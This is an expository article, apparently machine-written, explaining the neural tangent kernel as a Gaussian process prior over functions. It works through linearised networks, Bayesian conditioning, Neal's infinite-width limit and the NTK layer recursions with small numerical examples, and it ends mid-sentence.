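# The neural tangent kernel as a Gaussian process prior over functions

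## Networks, Gaussian processes and predictive distributions

The neural tangent kernel is a function of two inputs to a neural network. It measures how strongly the network's outputs at those inputs move together when its weights change slightly. Researchers use it to study how networks train, and also as the covariance of a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. This distribution serves as a prior, describing which functions are plausible before any data are observed. Exact formulas then update the prior on data to give predictions with error bars.

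Ordinary neural networks don't give error bars with their predictions. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of lecture notes from the University of Groningen, illustrates the problem with a model that learns a sine curve from inputs between −π and π. Outside that range its predictions are wrong, and a plain network would return them in the same form as its good ones. A model with uncertainty returns a mean and a standard deviation, and the standard deviation should grow outside the training range.

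### A network and its Jacobian

A neural network is a function f(x;θ) of an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and a long list of adjustable numbers θ. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) builds this function from neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, sums the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear "activation function" to the result. The neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and the network's width is the number of neurons in the largest of them. Below, "weights" includes the biases.

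Two weights are enough to show the machinery. Take one neuron with bias θ₁, squaring as its activation function, and an output weight θ₂:

f(x;θ) = θ₂(x + θ₁)²

Practical networks rarely use squaring, but it keeps the arithmetic short. At θ = (1, 2), the input x = 1 gives the output 2 × 2² = 8.

The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, one row per output. Here there is one output, so there is one row:

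J(x) = [2θ₂(x + θ₁), (x + θ₁)²]

At θ = (1, 2) and x = 1, the Jacobian is [8, 4]. Raising θ₁ by 0.01 should therefore raise the output by about 0.08, and it does, to 8.0802. The Jacobian depends on x (at x = 0 it is [4, 1]), so the same change to the weights has different effects at different inputs.

Training means choosing θ so that the outputs match known examples. A set of inputs X and their observed outputs, the labels y, form the context data, which most textbooks call "training data". A common measure of mismatch is half the sum of the squared errors. Its gradient with respect to the weights is J(X)ᵀ(f(X;θ) − y), where J(X) stacks the rows for all the inputs and ᵀ swaps rows and columns. Gradient descent repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of this gradient from θ. If the only example is x = 1 with label 10, the error is −2, the gradient is (−16, −8), and a step of size 0.01 moves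 the weights to (1.16, 2.08). The output rises from 8 to about 9.70, and more steps close the rest of the gap.

But many choices of weights fit that example perfectly. The pairs (1, 2.5) and (0, 10) both give exactly 10 at x = 1, yet at x = 2 they give 22.5 and 40. Petersen and Zech note that practical networks also typically have more weights than training examples, so the data leave a great deal undecided. Gradient descent settles on one solution, which depends on where it started, while a Bayesian treatment averages over all of them, weighting each by its plausibility.

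### Gaussian distributions and conditioning

A Gaussian distribution over one number has a mean and a variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. About 95% of the probability lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. A Gaussian distribution over several numbers has a mean for each number and a covariance for each pair. The covariance of a and b is the average of (a − mean of a)(b − mean of b). It is positive when a and b tend to be high together and zero when they vary independently. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1.

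Everything later rests on one property of this distribution: once some of the numbers are known, the remaining ones are still Gaussian, with a mean and covariance that have explicit formulas. Split the numbers into a group a, which is unknown, and a group b, which someone has observed. Let A and B be the covariance matrices within each group and C the matrix of covariances between them. Then, given b,

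mean of a = μₐ + C B⁻¹ (b − μ_b)

covariance of a = A − C B⁻¹ Cᵀ

where μₐ and μ_b are the means beforehand and B⁻¹ is the inverse matrix, which plays the part of division by B.

If a and b each contain one number, with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.6, observing b = 2 moves the mean of a to 1.2 and cuts its variance to 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. As Garnett (2023) explains in *Bayesian Optimization*, if b lands z standard deviations from its mean and the correlation is ρ, the mean of a moves by ρz of its own standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a is multiplied by √(1 − ρ²). A more surprising value of b moves the mean further but does not change how much the uncertainty shrinks.

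### Gaussian processes

*Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006), the standard textbook, defines a Gaussian process as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. For a random function f, these variables are the values f(x), one for each of the usually infinitely many inputs x. The process is fully determined by its mean function m(x), the expected value of f(x), and its kernel k(x,x′), the covariance between f(x) and f(x′). Any symmetric function can serve as the kernel if its covariance matrix for every finite set of inputs is positive semidefinite, so that no weighted sum of the function values has negative variance.

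The usual first example is the squared exponential kernel, k(x,x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2). Function values at nearby inputs have a covariance close to 1 and those at distant inputs have a covariance close to 0, so functions drawn from this prior are smooth. Adding further inputs doesn't change the joint distribution of the values at existing ones, so a computation involves only the context inputs and the query inputs where a prediction is needed.

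Labels are usually imperfect. The standard assumption is that y = f(x) + ε, where ε is observation noise: independent Gaussian error with mean 0 and variance σ². Before conditioning, the labels at X then have the distribution

y ~ N(m(X), k(X,X) + σ²I)

where k(X,X) is the matrix of kernel values for all pairs of context inputs and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This is the prior predictive distribution. Putting it into the conditioning rule gives, at a query input x\*,

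mean of f(x\*) = m(x\*) + k(x\*,X) [k(X,X) + σ²I]⁻¹ (y − m(X))

variance of f(x\*) = k(x\*,x\*) − k(x\*,X) [k(X,X) + σ²I]⁻¹ k(X,x\*)

This is the posterior distribution of the function value. The posterior predictive distribution of a new label has the same mean, with σ² added to the variance. The posterior mean is the prior mean plus a correction computed from the residuals y − m(X).

Under the squared exponential kernel, the covariance between f(0) and f(1) is about 0.61. Suppose the only label is y = 2 at x = 0, and σ² = 0.25. With a prior mean of 0 everywhere, the prediction at x = 1 has mean 0.61 × 2/1.25 ≈ 0.97 and variance 1 − 0.37/1.25 ≈ 0.71. With a prior mean of 1 everywhere, the mean becomes 1.49 and the variance is unchanged. At x = 3 the covariance with f(0) is only 0.01, so the prediction is almost the same as the prior.

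The posterior variance does not depend on the training labels y, which Rasmussen and Williams derive as a property of the Gaussian distribution. This makes it possible to compute the error bars before collecting any labels. But for a fixed kernel and noise level, labels that contradict the prior give error bars just as narrow as labels that agree with it, so the error bars can be no more reliable than the kernel.

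The kernel also determines how much the posterior mean shrinks each pattern in the labels. Each eigenvector of k(X,X) is a pattern across the context inputs, and its eigenvalue λ is the prior variance along that pattern. With a prior mean of zero, the posterior mean at the context inputs keeps a fraction λ/(λ + σ²) of each pattern in the labels. If σ² = 1, it keeps 91% of a pattern with λ = 10 and 9% of one with λ = 0.1. For most kernels used in practice, the large eigenvalues belong to slowly varying patterns, so the posterior mean smooths out rapid variation.

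The basic theory of Gaussian process prediction goes back at least to Norbert Wiener and Andrey Kolmogorov in the 1940s, with related work by the Danish astronomer T. N. Thiele in 1880. Geostatisticians call the method kriging, after the mining engineer D. G. Krige. It can be very accurate. Rasmussen and Williams used it to predict a torque in a seven-jointed robot arm from 21 measurements of position, velocity and acceleration. Its squared error was 0.011, against 0.075 for linear regression, on a scale where always guessing the average scores about 1. They had 44,484 training examples but used an approximation built on 4,096 of them, because the computation needed for the exact formulas grows with the cube of the number of examples.

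### Uncertainty about the function and observation noise

The posterior predictive variance is the sum of the variance of f(x\*), which measures uncertainty about the function and shrinks as context data accumulate near x\*, and the noise variance σ², which stays the same however much data there is. In the worked example, a new label at x = 1 has variance 0.71 + 0.25 = 0.96, and more data could not reduce it below 0.25. The literature often calls uncertainty about the function "epistemic" and noise "aleatoric". The variance of f(x\*) is the one to report when estimating the underlying curve, but checking predictions against new labels requires including σ² as well.

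The line between the two depends on the model. Rasmussen and Williams generated data from a Gaussian process with a length-scale of 1 (roughly the distance over which the function changes noticeably) and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. They then fitted the same data with the wrong length-scales, adjusting the other settings to fit. With a length-scale of 0.3, the fitted noise fell to 0.00005, and the model treated every bump as signal, with error bars that grew rapidly between the points. With a length-scale of 3, the fitted noise rose to 0.89, and the model treated most of the variation as noise around a slow curve. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) makes the general point that the split is a modelling convention, and that the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model class.

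The data can still help to choose between kernels. The marginal likelihood is the density that the prior predictive distribution assigns to the labels that occurred. With S = k(X,X) + σ²I, r = y − m(X) and n labels, its logarithm is

−½ rᵀS⁻¹r − ½ log|S| − (n/2) log 2π

The first term penalises a poor fit. The second penalises a prior that spreads its probability over too many possible sets of labels, since the determinant |S| grows with that spread. In the length-scale experiment, this score was clearly best at the true setting of 1.

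### The integral over weights

The same logic applies to a network in principle. Put a prior distribution p(θ) on the weights. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, p(θ | X, y), in proportion to p(y | X, θ) p(θ), and the posterior predictive distribution averages over it:

p(y\* | x\*, X, y) = ∫ p(y\* | x\*, θ) p(θ | X, y) dθ

In the Toronto lecture *Infinite Limits and Overparameterization*, Grosse (2021) calls this the weight-space view of Bayesian regression. The function-space view works with the function's values instead of the weights, as a Gaussian process does. If the model's output is linear in its weights and the prior and noise are Gaussian, both views are exact and give identical predictions. The log posterior is then quadratic in the weights, so the posterior is Gaussian and the integral has a closed form.

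The posterior over an ordinary network's weights is not Gaussian. In the two-weight example with the label 10 at x = 1, the log-posterior contains the term (10 − θ₂(1 + θ₁)²)², a polynomial of degree six. The weights that fit well lie near the curve θ₂ = 10/(1 + θ₁)², which has two separate branches, one through (1, 2.5) and the other through (−3, 2.5). With two weights, a computer can still approximate the integral on a grid, using 10,000 evaluations for 100 values per weight. Each additional weight multiplies the number of evaluations by 100, so a grid becomes infeasible long before the millions of weights in a modest image classifier. Gillis and Trappenberg describe the posterior as intractable for all but the simplest networks.

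One alternative is to approximate the Bayesian prediction by drawing weight vectors from the posterior by simulation and averaging their predictions, as *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2026) does. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that, given a good starting point, sampling now takes about as long as ordinary training. They cite a network of 11.2 million weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Exact Bayesian prediction is out of reach for such a network, but sampling reached 91% accuracy, against 90% for an ensemble of separately trained networks, and also gave the correct labels higher probability. They name adequate exploration of the posterior, which has many separate peaks, as one of the two core problems still to solve.

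Another approach is to linearise the network by replacing f(x;θ) with its first-order Taylor expansion in the weights around a chosen point θ₀. The output is then linear in θ, so the predictive distribution again has a closed form and requires no sampling. The kernel is computed from the network's Jacobian with respect to the weights at θ₀.

The formulas are exact for the linear approximation but not for the network. Petersen and Zech bound the gap between the two outputs by L‖θ − θ₀‖², where ‖θ − θ₀‖ is the distance the weights have moved and L limits how fast the Jacobian changes. In the example, moving θ₁ from 1 to 1.01 produces an error of 0.0002 at x = 1. Moving it to 2 produces an error of 2, since the network gives 18 and the linear approximation 16. Extremely wide networks can fit the data with very small changes to their weights, so the approximation is good for them. It is less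 clear how good it is for the networks people use in practice. Grosse noted in 2021 that linearised training still fell short of the best results from full networks, and took this as a sign that real networks probably do more than fit a linear model on fixed random features.

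## From Gaussian weights to a Gaussian process, 1992 to 1996

A linearised network with Gaussian weights is a Gaussian process. Its mean and kernel follow from the algebra of Bayesian linear regression, with the network's Jacobian in place of the input variables. This algebra was first used on neural networks in the early 1990s. *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (MacKay, 1992) linearised a trained network to put error bars on its outputs. Neal (1994) obtained a Gaussian process without linearisation, from very wide networks with random weights.

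### The prior over functions

Write δ = θ − θ₀ for the change in the weights from the linearisation point. The linearised network is then

f(x;θ₀) + J(x)δ

The first term does not depend on δ. The second is a sum over the P weights of each derivative at x times the corresponding entry of δ. This is a linear regression. Its coefficients are the entries of δ, and its features, the fixed functions of the input that the coefficients multiply, are the derivatives.

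Now let δ ~ N(μ, Σ), where μ holds the P prior means and Σ is the P × P prior covariance matrix. Any weighted sum of jointly Gaussian numbers is Gaussian. The outputs at any finite set of inputs are all weighted sums of the same δ, plus constants, so the linearised network is a Gaussian process. Averaging over δ gives the mean function and the kernel:

m(x) = f(x;θ₀) + J(x)μ

k(x,x′) = E[J(x)(δ − μ)(δ − μ)ᵀJ(x′)ᵀ] = J(x)ΣJ(x′)ᵀ

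If the weights are independent with equal variance, so that Σ = s²I, the kernel is s² times the empirical NTK. The outputs at x and x′ then have a large covariance when the same weights affect both. For a network with several outputs, k(x,x′) is a matrix with one row and one column per output.

A network with two weights, f = a·tanh(bx), is enough to follow the whole calculation. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, b sets how steep the curve is, and a sets its height. The Jacobian is

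J(x) = [tanh(bx), a·x·(1 − tanh²(bx))]

At θ₀ = (1,1) this gives J(1) = [0.7616, 0.4200] and J(2) = [0.9640, 0.1413]. With μ = 0 and Σ = I, the kernel is a dot product of Jacobian rows, so k(1,1) = 0.7616² + 0.4200² = 0.756, k(2,1) = 0.794 and k(2,2) = 0.949. Before any data, the output at x = 1 has mean 0.762 and standard deviation 0.87, the output at x = 2 has mean 0.964 and standard deviation 0.97, and their correlation is 0.94. The correlation is high because most of the variation comes from a, which scales both outputs. At x = 0 both derivatives are zero, so every function drawn from this prior passes through the origin, as the network does for all values of a and b.

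The identity matrix is a convenient choice for Σ, but it makes the prior over functions depend on how the network is parameterized. Suppose we rewrite the network with b = 10c and put the identity prior on (a, c). The derivative with respect to c is ten times the derivative with respect to b, so k(1,1) rises from 0.756 to 18.2. The network can still compute the same functions, but the prior over them is very different. Williams, Qazaz and colleagues made a related point in 1995 in *On the Relationship Between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density*. They argued that an identity prior is not very sensible in general, because its meaning changes with the type of feature, and that people should choose the weight prior to approximate a covariance function they want.

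### Conditioning on context data

With the kernel in hand, the conditioning formulas for Gaussian processes apply unchanged. Let r = y − f(X;θ₀) − J(X)μ be the residuals. Then

mean of f(x\*) = f(x\*;θ₀) + J(x\*)μ + k(x\*,X)[k(X,X) + σ²I]⁻¹ r

and the variance formula stays as it was, with J(x)ΣJ(x′)ᵀ as the kernel.

In the example, let the noise variance be 0.1 and let the only context point be x = 1 with label y = 1.2. The network at θ₀ outputs 0.7616 there, so the residual is 0.4384. At x = 2 the mean moves from 0.964 to

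0.9640 + (0.7935/0.8564) × 0.4384 = 1.370

and the variance falls from 0.949 to 0.9493 − 0.7935²/0.8564 = 0.214.

The term f(x;θ₀) appears in both the prediction and r, but published formulas often omit it. In *Tractable Uncertainty-Aware Meta-Learning*, Park, Almecija and colleagues (2026) write the prior mean as J(x)μ. That is correct for the change in the output since θ₀, but predicting a label also requires f(x;θ₀). In *Fast Adaptation with Linearized Neural Networks*, Maddox, Tang and colleagues (2021) consider the model with and without the term, and call the choice of mean function "somewhat unimportant" compared with the covariance. That is reasonable when there are plenty of data, but the choice matters more with one context point. In the example, omitting f(x;θ₀) from both places lowers the prediction at x = 2 from 1.370 to 1.112, a difference of more than half a posterior standard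 deviation.

The same predictions come from working with the weights. Write J for J(X). Up to a constant, the log posterior of δ is

−‖y − f(X;θ₀) − Jδ‖²/(2σ²) − ½(δ − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(δ − μ)

This is quadratic in δ, so the posterior is Gaussian. Completing the square gives its covariance and mean:

covariance of δ = A⁻¹, where A = Σ⁻¹ + σ⁻²JᵀJ

mean of δ = μ + σ⁻²A⁻¹Jᵀr

The prediction at x\* therefore has mean f(x\*;θ₀) + J(x\*)μ + σ⁻²J(x\*)A⁻¹Jᵀr and variance J(x\*)A⁻¹J(x\*)ᵀ. These expressions look different from the Gaussian process formulas, but they are equal. Rasmussen and Williams prove it in their chapter *Regression* for any fixed set of features. The proof starts by multiplying A by ΣJᵀ:

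AΣJᵀ = Jᵀ + σ⁻²JᵀJΣJᵀ = σ⁻²Jᵀ(JΣJᵀ + σ²I)

Multiplying by A⁻¹ on the left and by the inverse of the bracket on the right gives

ΣJᵀ(JΣJᵀ + σ²I)⁻¹ = σ⁻²A⁻¹Jᵀ

Put J(x\*) in front and r behind, and the left side is the Gaussian process correction to the mean while the right side is the weight-space one. The variances need one more step. Since A⁻¹A = I, multiplying by Σ on the right gives A⁻¹ + σ⁻²A⁻¹JᵀJΣ = Σ. Substituting the previous line yields

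A⁻¹ = Σ − ΣJᵀ(JΣJᵀ + σ²I)⁻¹JΣ

This is a case of Woodbury's identity, a general rule for inverting a matrix after adding a product of smaller matrices to it. Multiplying by J(x\*) on the left and right gives the Gaussian process variance.

In the example, A is the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (6.800, 3.199) and (3.199, 2.764). The posterior mean weights are a = 1.390 and b = 1.215, their variances are 0.323 and 0.794, and their covariance is −0.373. With these values, the weight-space formulas give 1.370 and 0.214 again. The single label constrains a more than b because the output at x = 1 is more sensitive to a. The covariance is negative because a higher curve with a gentler slope fits the label about as well.

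The choice between the two forms depends on which takes less computation. The weight-space form inverts a P × P matrix, and the function-space form inverts an n × n matrix for n context points and one output. With a million weights and a thousand context points, the first matrix has a trillion entries and the second has a million. Maddox and colleagues expect the function-space form to be faster for most networks, since they usually have more weights than training examples. The formula for the function-space variance in their paper has a stray factor of σ², which would give 0.021 instead of 0.214 in the example.

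### The kernel's rank

The kernel matrix for M inputs is JΣJᵀ, where J has M rows and P columns. The rank of a product of matrices cannot exceed the rank of any factor, so this matrix has rank at most P however many inputs there are. A Gaussian process whose kernel matrices have bounded rank is called degenerate.

With two weights, the row J(3) is a linear combination of the first two rows, −0.377 × J(1) + 1.330 × J(2). In every function from the linearised prior, the departure from the prior mean at x = 3 is therefore the same combination of the departures at x = 1 and x = 2. Noise-free observations at x = 1 and x = 2 fix the whole function, so the posterior variance is zero everywhere. With the squared exponential kernel, no finite number of observations can reduce the variance to zero everywhere, because the kernel corresponds to infinitely many features.

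Noise slows the process but does not stop it. For models that are linear in their weights, Williams and colleagues proved that the variance of the function, averaged over the n context inputs, is at most σ²P/n. With two weights (P = 2), σ² = 0.1 and 100 context points, the bound is 0.002, however badly a two-weight curve fits the data. Narrow error bars here mean that the data have closely determined the weights, but the true function may still lie outside the model.

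A large network with few context points is at the opposite extreme. The Woodbury expression for A⁻¹ subtracts from Σ a matrix of rank at most n, the number of context points. With a million independent weights and a thousand context points, at least 999,000 directions in weight space keep exactly their prior variance. If the Jacobian at a query input lies mostly along those directions, the prediction there stays close to the prior. So with few data the choice of Σ matters a great deal, and the data can't correct most of it.

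### Error bars around trained weights

People usually compute error bars after training a network, so the trained weights are a natural point at which to linearise it. Denker and LeCun did this for a network that recognised handwritten digits in *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*, presented at a 1990 conference. They approximated the distribution over weights by a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, then used the gradient of each output to turn the spread in the weights into a spread in the output. To reduce computation, they used only the diagonal of the matrix of second derivatives, which ignores correlations between weights.

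MacKay made the idea part of a full Bayesian framework. Let θ̂ be the weights with the highest posterior density. Training reaches such a point, at least locally, when its loss is the squared error plus a suitable penalty on large weights, which plays the role of a Gaussian prior. The framework approximates the posterior around θ̂ by a Gaussian with covariance A⁻¹, where A is now the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior. Linearising the output at θ̂ then gives the variance of a new label as

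J(x)A⁻¹J(x)ᵀ + σ²

The first term has the same form as the weight-space variance above, but the Hessian also contains terms that multiply the residuals by the network's second derivatives. Without these terms, A becomes Σ⁻¹ + σ⁻²JᵀJ, and the error bar is exactly the posterior variance of the Gaussian process obtained by linearising the network at θ̂.

The means agree too. The log posterior of the real network has zero gradient at θ̂, and so does that of the linearised network, because the two networks have the same outputs and Jacobian there. The linearised network's posterior is Gaussian, so its peak is also its mean. Conditioning the linearised network on the same training data therefore gives the trained network's predictions, with error bars.

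For the two-weight example, with the same prior and the same label, θ̂ is about (1.386, 1.197). At x = 2, the trained network outputs 1.363, and the variance of the function is 0.220 without the additional terms, 0.187 with the full Hessian, and 0.125 if one keeps only the diagonal, as Denker and LeCun did. The size of these differences reflects the single data point and deliberately tiny network, but they show that the linearised error bar depends on which matrix one inverts.

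The labels also affect the error bars here, unlike in a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, because they determine θ̂, which determines the Jacobian. Researchers call modern forms of this method the linearised Laplace approximation.

In addition to computing error bars, MacKay used the marginal likelihood, which he called the "evidence", to compare network architectures and to choose the form and strength of the penalty on large weights. He reported that the evidence correlated well with performance on new data when the models were well matched to the problem, and he presented his framework as a way to detect poor assumptions.

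Williams and colleagues examined how such error bars change as data accumulate. For models linear in their weights, adding a data point never increases the variance of the function anywhere, and a single observation at an input brings the variance there below the noise variance σ². In the example, where σ² = 0.1, the variance at x = 1 falls from 0.756 to 0.088. They also ran a small test on a nonlinear network with two hidden units, trained on 200 noisy points from a sine curve. Its error bars narrowed where the data were dense, in much the same way as those of the linear models.

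They pointed out that when most of the data lie in one region and a single point lies far away, the crowded region determines the estimate of σ². If that estimate is small, the error bar at the isolated point shrinks to nearly the same level, and the model is very confident about a region where it has one observation. This problem comes from assuming equal noise everywhere, and they were working on models in which the noise varies with the input.

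### Neal's infinite networks

Neal's complaint was instead that a network's weights have no direct meaning, which makes it hard to say what a prior over them expresses. The important thing is the prior over functions that it implies, which can have a simple form if the network is wide enough.

Take a network with one hidden layer of N neurons,

f(x) = (a₁·tanh(b₁x) + … + a_N·tanh(b_N x))/√N

and draw all the weights independently from N(0,1). The terms in the sum are independent and identically distributed, and each has finite variance. The central limit theorem, which says that the sum of many such terms is close to Gaussian, then applies to the output at any one input. A version of the theorem for several variables applies to the outputs at any finite set of inputs, so in the limit of infinite N the random network is a Gaussian process. Its mean is zero and its kernel is

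K(x,x′) = E[tanh(bx)·tanh(bx′)]

where the average is over one hidden weight b. This is the NNGP kernel for the network. The division by √N keeps the variance from growing with the width.

The variance at x = 1 is 0.394 for every N, but the shape of the distribution changes with N. Excess kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, and is zero for a Gaussian. The output of a single neuron has an excess kurtosis of about 1.9 at x = 1, and the output of N neurons has 1.9/N, so a hundred neurons are close to Gaussian in this respect.

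This argument does not linearise the network. The hidden weights can take any values that the prior allows, and the outputs are those of the real network. However, the result is exact only at infinite width, whereas a linearised network is a Gaussian process at every width. The two constructions also give different kernels for the same architecture. Linearising the wide network around random weights, with an identity-covariance prior on the weight changes, adds a contribution from the hidden weights. As the width grows, the linearised network's kernel at x = 1 approaches the analytic NTK value of 0.859, compared with 0.394 for Neal's kernel.

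Neal's Gaussian result depends on the output weights having finite variance. With a Gaussian prior on those weights, the limiting functions can be smooth or as rough as Brownian motion, depending on the activation function and the prior for the hidden weights. Certain heavy-tailed priors with infinite variance on the output weights lead to limits that are not Gaussian processes. Neal thought that networks with several hidden layers were most interesting with a mixture of Gaussian and non-Gaussian priors. He also concluded, contrary to common practice, that with a suitable prior there is no need to limit a network's size to avoid overfitting.

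Neal (1996) developed the argument further in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, a revised version of his doctoral thesis. As Williams noted in *Computing with Infinite Networks*, Neal had shown that the limit is a Gaussian process but hadn't supplied the covariance function needed for predictions. Williams derived that function analytically for certain activation functions and weight priors, which allowed predictions with an infinitely wide network in time proportional to n³, where n is the number of training examples. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017) later extended the argument to deeper networks, one layer at a time, in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*. They also noted that the network's outputs become independent in the limit, even though they share the same hidden neurons, so such a network can't use what it learns about one output to predict another.

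### Where the linearised prior is exact

After the Taylor expansion that linearises the network, every step is exact at any width. Gaussian weights give a Gaussian process over functions, Gaussian noise gives Gaussian labels, the posterior has a closed form, and computing it in weight space or function space gives the same answer. These steps require a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise with known variance. Classification violates the noise condition, because class labels are not numbers with Gaussian errors. The prior over functions is still a Gaussian process, but the posterior has no closed form, so Maddox and colleagues use further approximations.

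The Taylor expansion is the one approximation between the real network and the predictions, and it is accurate only for small changes in the weights. In the worked example it seems very accurate at first. At x = 2, the real network with the posterior mean weights (1.390, 1.215) gives 1.368, and the linearised network gives 1.370.

Under the prior, the linearised network can differ from the real one even in sign. If b moves down by 2, which is two prior standard deviations, and a stays at 1, the real network gives −0.762 at x = 1 and the linearised one gives −0.078. At x = 2 they give −0.964 and 0.681. The two priors over functions also differ. For large positive x, tanh(bx) is close to 1 or −1 depending on the sign of b, and b is negative 16% of the time under this prior. The real network's output there has mean 0.68 and variance 1.53, and its distribution is a mixture of two Gaussians. The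 linearised network's output has mean 1 and variance 1.

The linearised network is also a worse approximation to the real one away from the posterior mean, and b still has a standard deviation of 0.89. If b is one standard deviation below its mean and a rises to 1.809, as their covariance implies, the linearised network outputs 1.094 at x = 1, close to the label of 1.2. The real network with the same weights outputs 0.566, two noise standard deviations below the label. At x = 2, the linearised network outputs 1.648 and the real one outputs 1.031. The variance of 0.214 is therefore exact for the linearised network, but some of the weight vectors that contribute to it fit the data poorly in the real network.

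How much this matters depends on what the linearised network is for. If it stands in for the real network, its error bars are supposed to describe the real network's uncertainty. The expansion then has to be accurate for all weights with appreciable probability, and the discrepancies above are errors. Tighter priors, more data and greater width can all help, by keeping the plausible weights near θ₀ or by making the Jacobian change less as the weights move away from it.

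The linearized network can also be a model in its own right, an option that Maddox and colleagues state explicitly. Then −0.078 is a legitimate prior draw, and its disagreement with the tanh network doesn't matter. The functions f(x;θ₀) + J(x)δ are a family of curves that someone chose, with features taken from the network. Park and colleagues take this approach, choosing θ₀, μ and Σ so that the Gaussian process itself assigns high probability to the labels in a collection of training tasks. The weight changes no longer need to be small, but the prior still has to suit the data. The marginal likelihood and the errors on held-out labels test this, and neither depends on the original network's outputs at any weights other than θ₀.

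## Why wide networks behave linearly, 2018 to 2019

A linearised network approximates the real one only while the weights stay close to θ₀. Two papers proved that gradient descent keeps them close enough if the network is very wide. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) named the kernel and proved that, as the width goes to infinity, it stops depending on the random initial weights and stops changing during training. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) proved that the whole network then follows its linearisation throughout training, and bounded the gap between the two.

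Jacot and colleagues wanted to know what the training of a deep network converges to. This is hard to answer by tracking the weights, because the loss has many saddle points and valleys as a function of them. The squared error is convex in the network's outputs, so they tracked the outputs instead. When gradient descent takes very small steps, the outputs at the training inputs change at a rate equal to the empirical NTK times the current errors, and this is exact at any width. But the empirical NTK depends on the weights, so in a finite network it is random at initialization and changes during training.

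### The NTK parametrisation

The wide tanh network in the previous section had a factor of 1/√N to keep its variance from growing with its width. The standard parametrisation has no such factor, and instead draws the initial weights with variance proportional to 1/N. The NTK parametrisation draws them with variance 1 and puts the factor into every layer, so that a neuron's input is

h = (w₁φ(h₁) + … + w_Nφ(h_N))/√N + b

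where h₁ to h_N are the inputs to the neurons in the layer before, φ is the activation function, the w's are weights and b is the bias.

The two parametrisations give the same random functions at the start, but their derivatives differ, so gradient descent moves the weights differently. Because the factor 1/√N makes the output less sensitive to each weight, Jacot and colleagues multiplied the biases by 0.1 to stop them dominating training. They used a learning rate of 1.0 and reported that the network behaves much like an ordinary network of width 100 with a learning rate of 0.01.

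Lee and colleagues showed that a network in the standard parametrisation also becomes linear if its learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but its kernel can differ. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, point out that with one shared learning rate in this parametrisation, the first layer and the biases do not train in the infinite-width limit. A network with one hidden layer and no biases then trains only its output weights, and its kernel is K instead of Θ. Using a separate learning rate for each layer restores Θ.

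### Small changes that add up

In the wide tanh network, the output can change by a finite amount while each weight barely moves. The network has N hidden weights and N output weights, and the output's derivative with respect to each has a factor of 1/√N. Suppose gradient descent has to raise the output at x = 1 by 1. It moves each weight in proportion to that weight's derivative, so the product of the movement and the derivative is never negative. The 2N products are each of order 1/N and add up to 1. The effects of random movements of the same size would mostly cancel, changing the output by only about 1/√N.

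In the linear approximation, the weights travel a total distance of 1/√Θ(1,1). With the value of 0.859 from the previous section, this is 1.08 at any large width. Each weight typically moves by 0.076 when N = 100 and by 0.0076 when N = 10,000, compared with a typical starting size of 1.

The error of the linear approximation depends on the Hessian H, here the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. For a weight change δ, the leading error is ½δᵀHδ, which is at most half the size of H's largest eigenvalue times the squared distance ‖δ‖². The distance doesn't grow with the width. Weights in different neurons never multiply each other, so H consists of separate 2 × 2 blocks, one per neuron, and each block carries a factor of 1/√N. The error therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√N. (The largest of the N random output weights grows very slowly with N, which adds a logarithmic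 factor.)

*On the linearity of large non-linear models* (2020) extends the argument to deep networks with a linear output layer, where the size of the Hessian falls as 1/√N with width N while the gradient keeps its size. It also shows that not every infinitely wide network becomes linear. For example, the argument fails if the output f is squared, because the Hessian of f² contains the term 2J(x)ᵀJ(x), whose largest eigenvalue is twice the empirical NTK at x and does not shrink with width.

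In the infinite-width limit, each hidden neuron's output also changes by a vanishing amount during training. Jacot and colleagues stress that the lower layers still learn, because these small changes add up to a significant one. The lower layers' learning contributes a separate term to the kernel.

### The kernels, layer by layer

At initialisation, both limiting kernels follow from a recursion over the layers. Let c_w and c_b be the variances of the weights and biases, and d the number of input variables. For the first layer,

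K¹(x,x′) = c_w·(x·x′)/d + c_b and Θ¹ = K¹

For each further layer, let u and v be Gaussian numbers with mean zero, whose variances and covariance are the values of Kˡ at the inputs x and x′. Then

Kˡ⁺¹(x,x′) = c_w·E[φ(u)φ(v)] + c_b

Θˡ⁺¹(x,x′) = Kˡ⁺¹(x,x′) + c_w·Θˡ(x,x′)·E[φ′(u)φ′(v)]

The recursion for K applies Neal's argument to each layer in turn. In the recursion for Θ, the first term comes from training the weights and bias of the newest layer, and the second from training the layers below it. The factor E[φ′(u)φ′(v)] measures how well changes in the lower layers pass through the activation function at both inputs. Jacot and colleagues proved that the empirical NTK converges to this Θ as the hidden widths go to infinity one after another, starting with the first layer. The limit depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variances at initialisation.

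The ReLU activation function, max(0,h), gives both averages in closed form. If α is the angle between the two inputs as the layer below represents them, and both have variance 1, then

E[φ(u)φ(v)] = (sin α + (π − α)cos α)/(2π)

E[φ′(u)φ′(v)] = (π − α)/(2π)

Consider a network with one hidden layer and no biases, as *The Spectral Bias of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2022) defines it:

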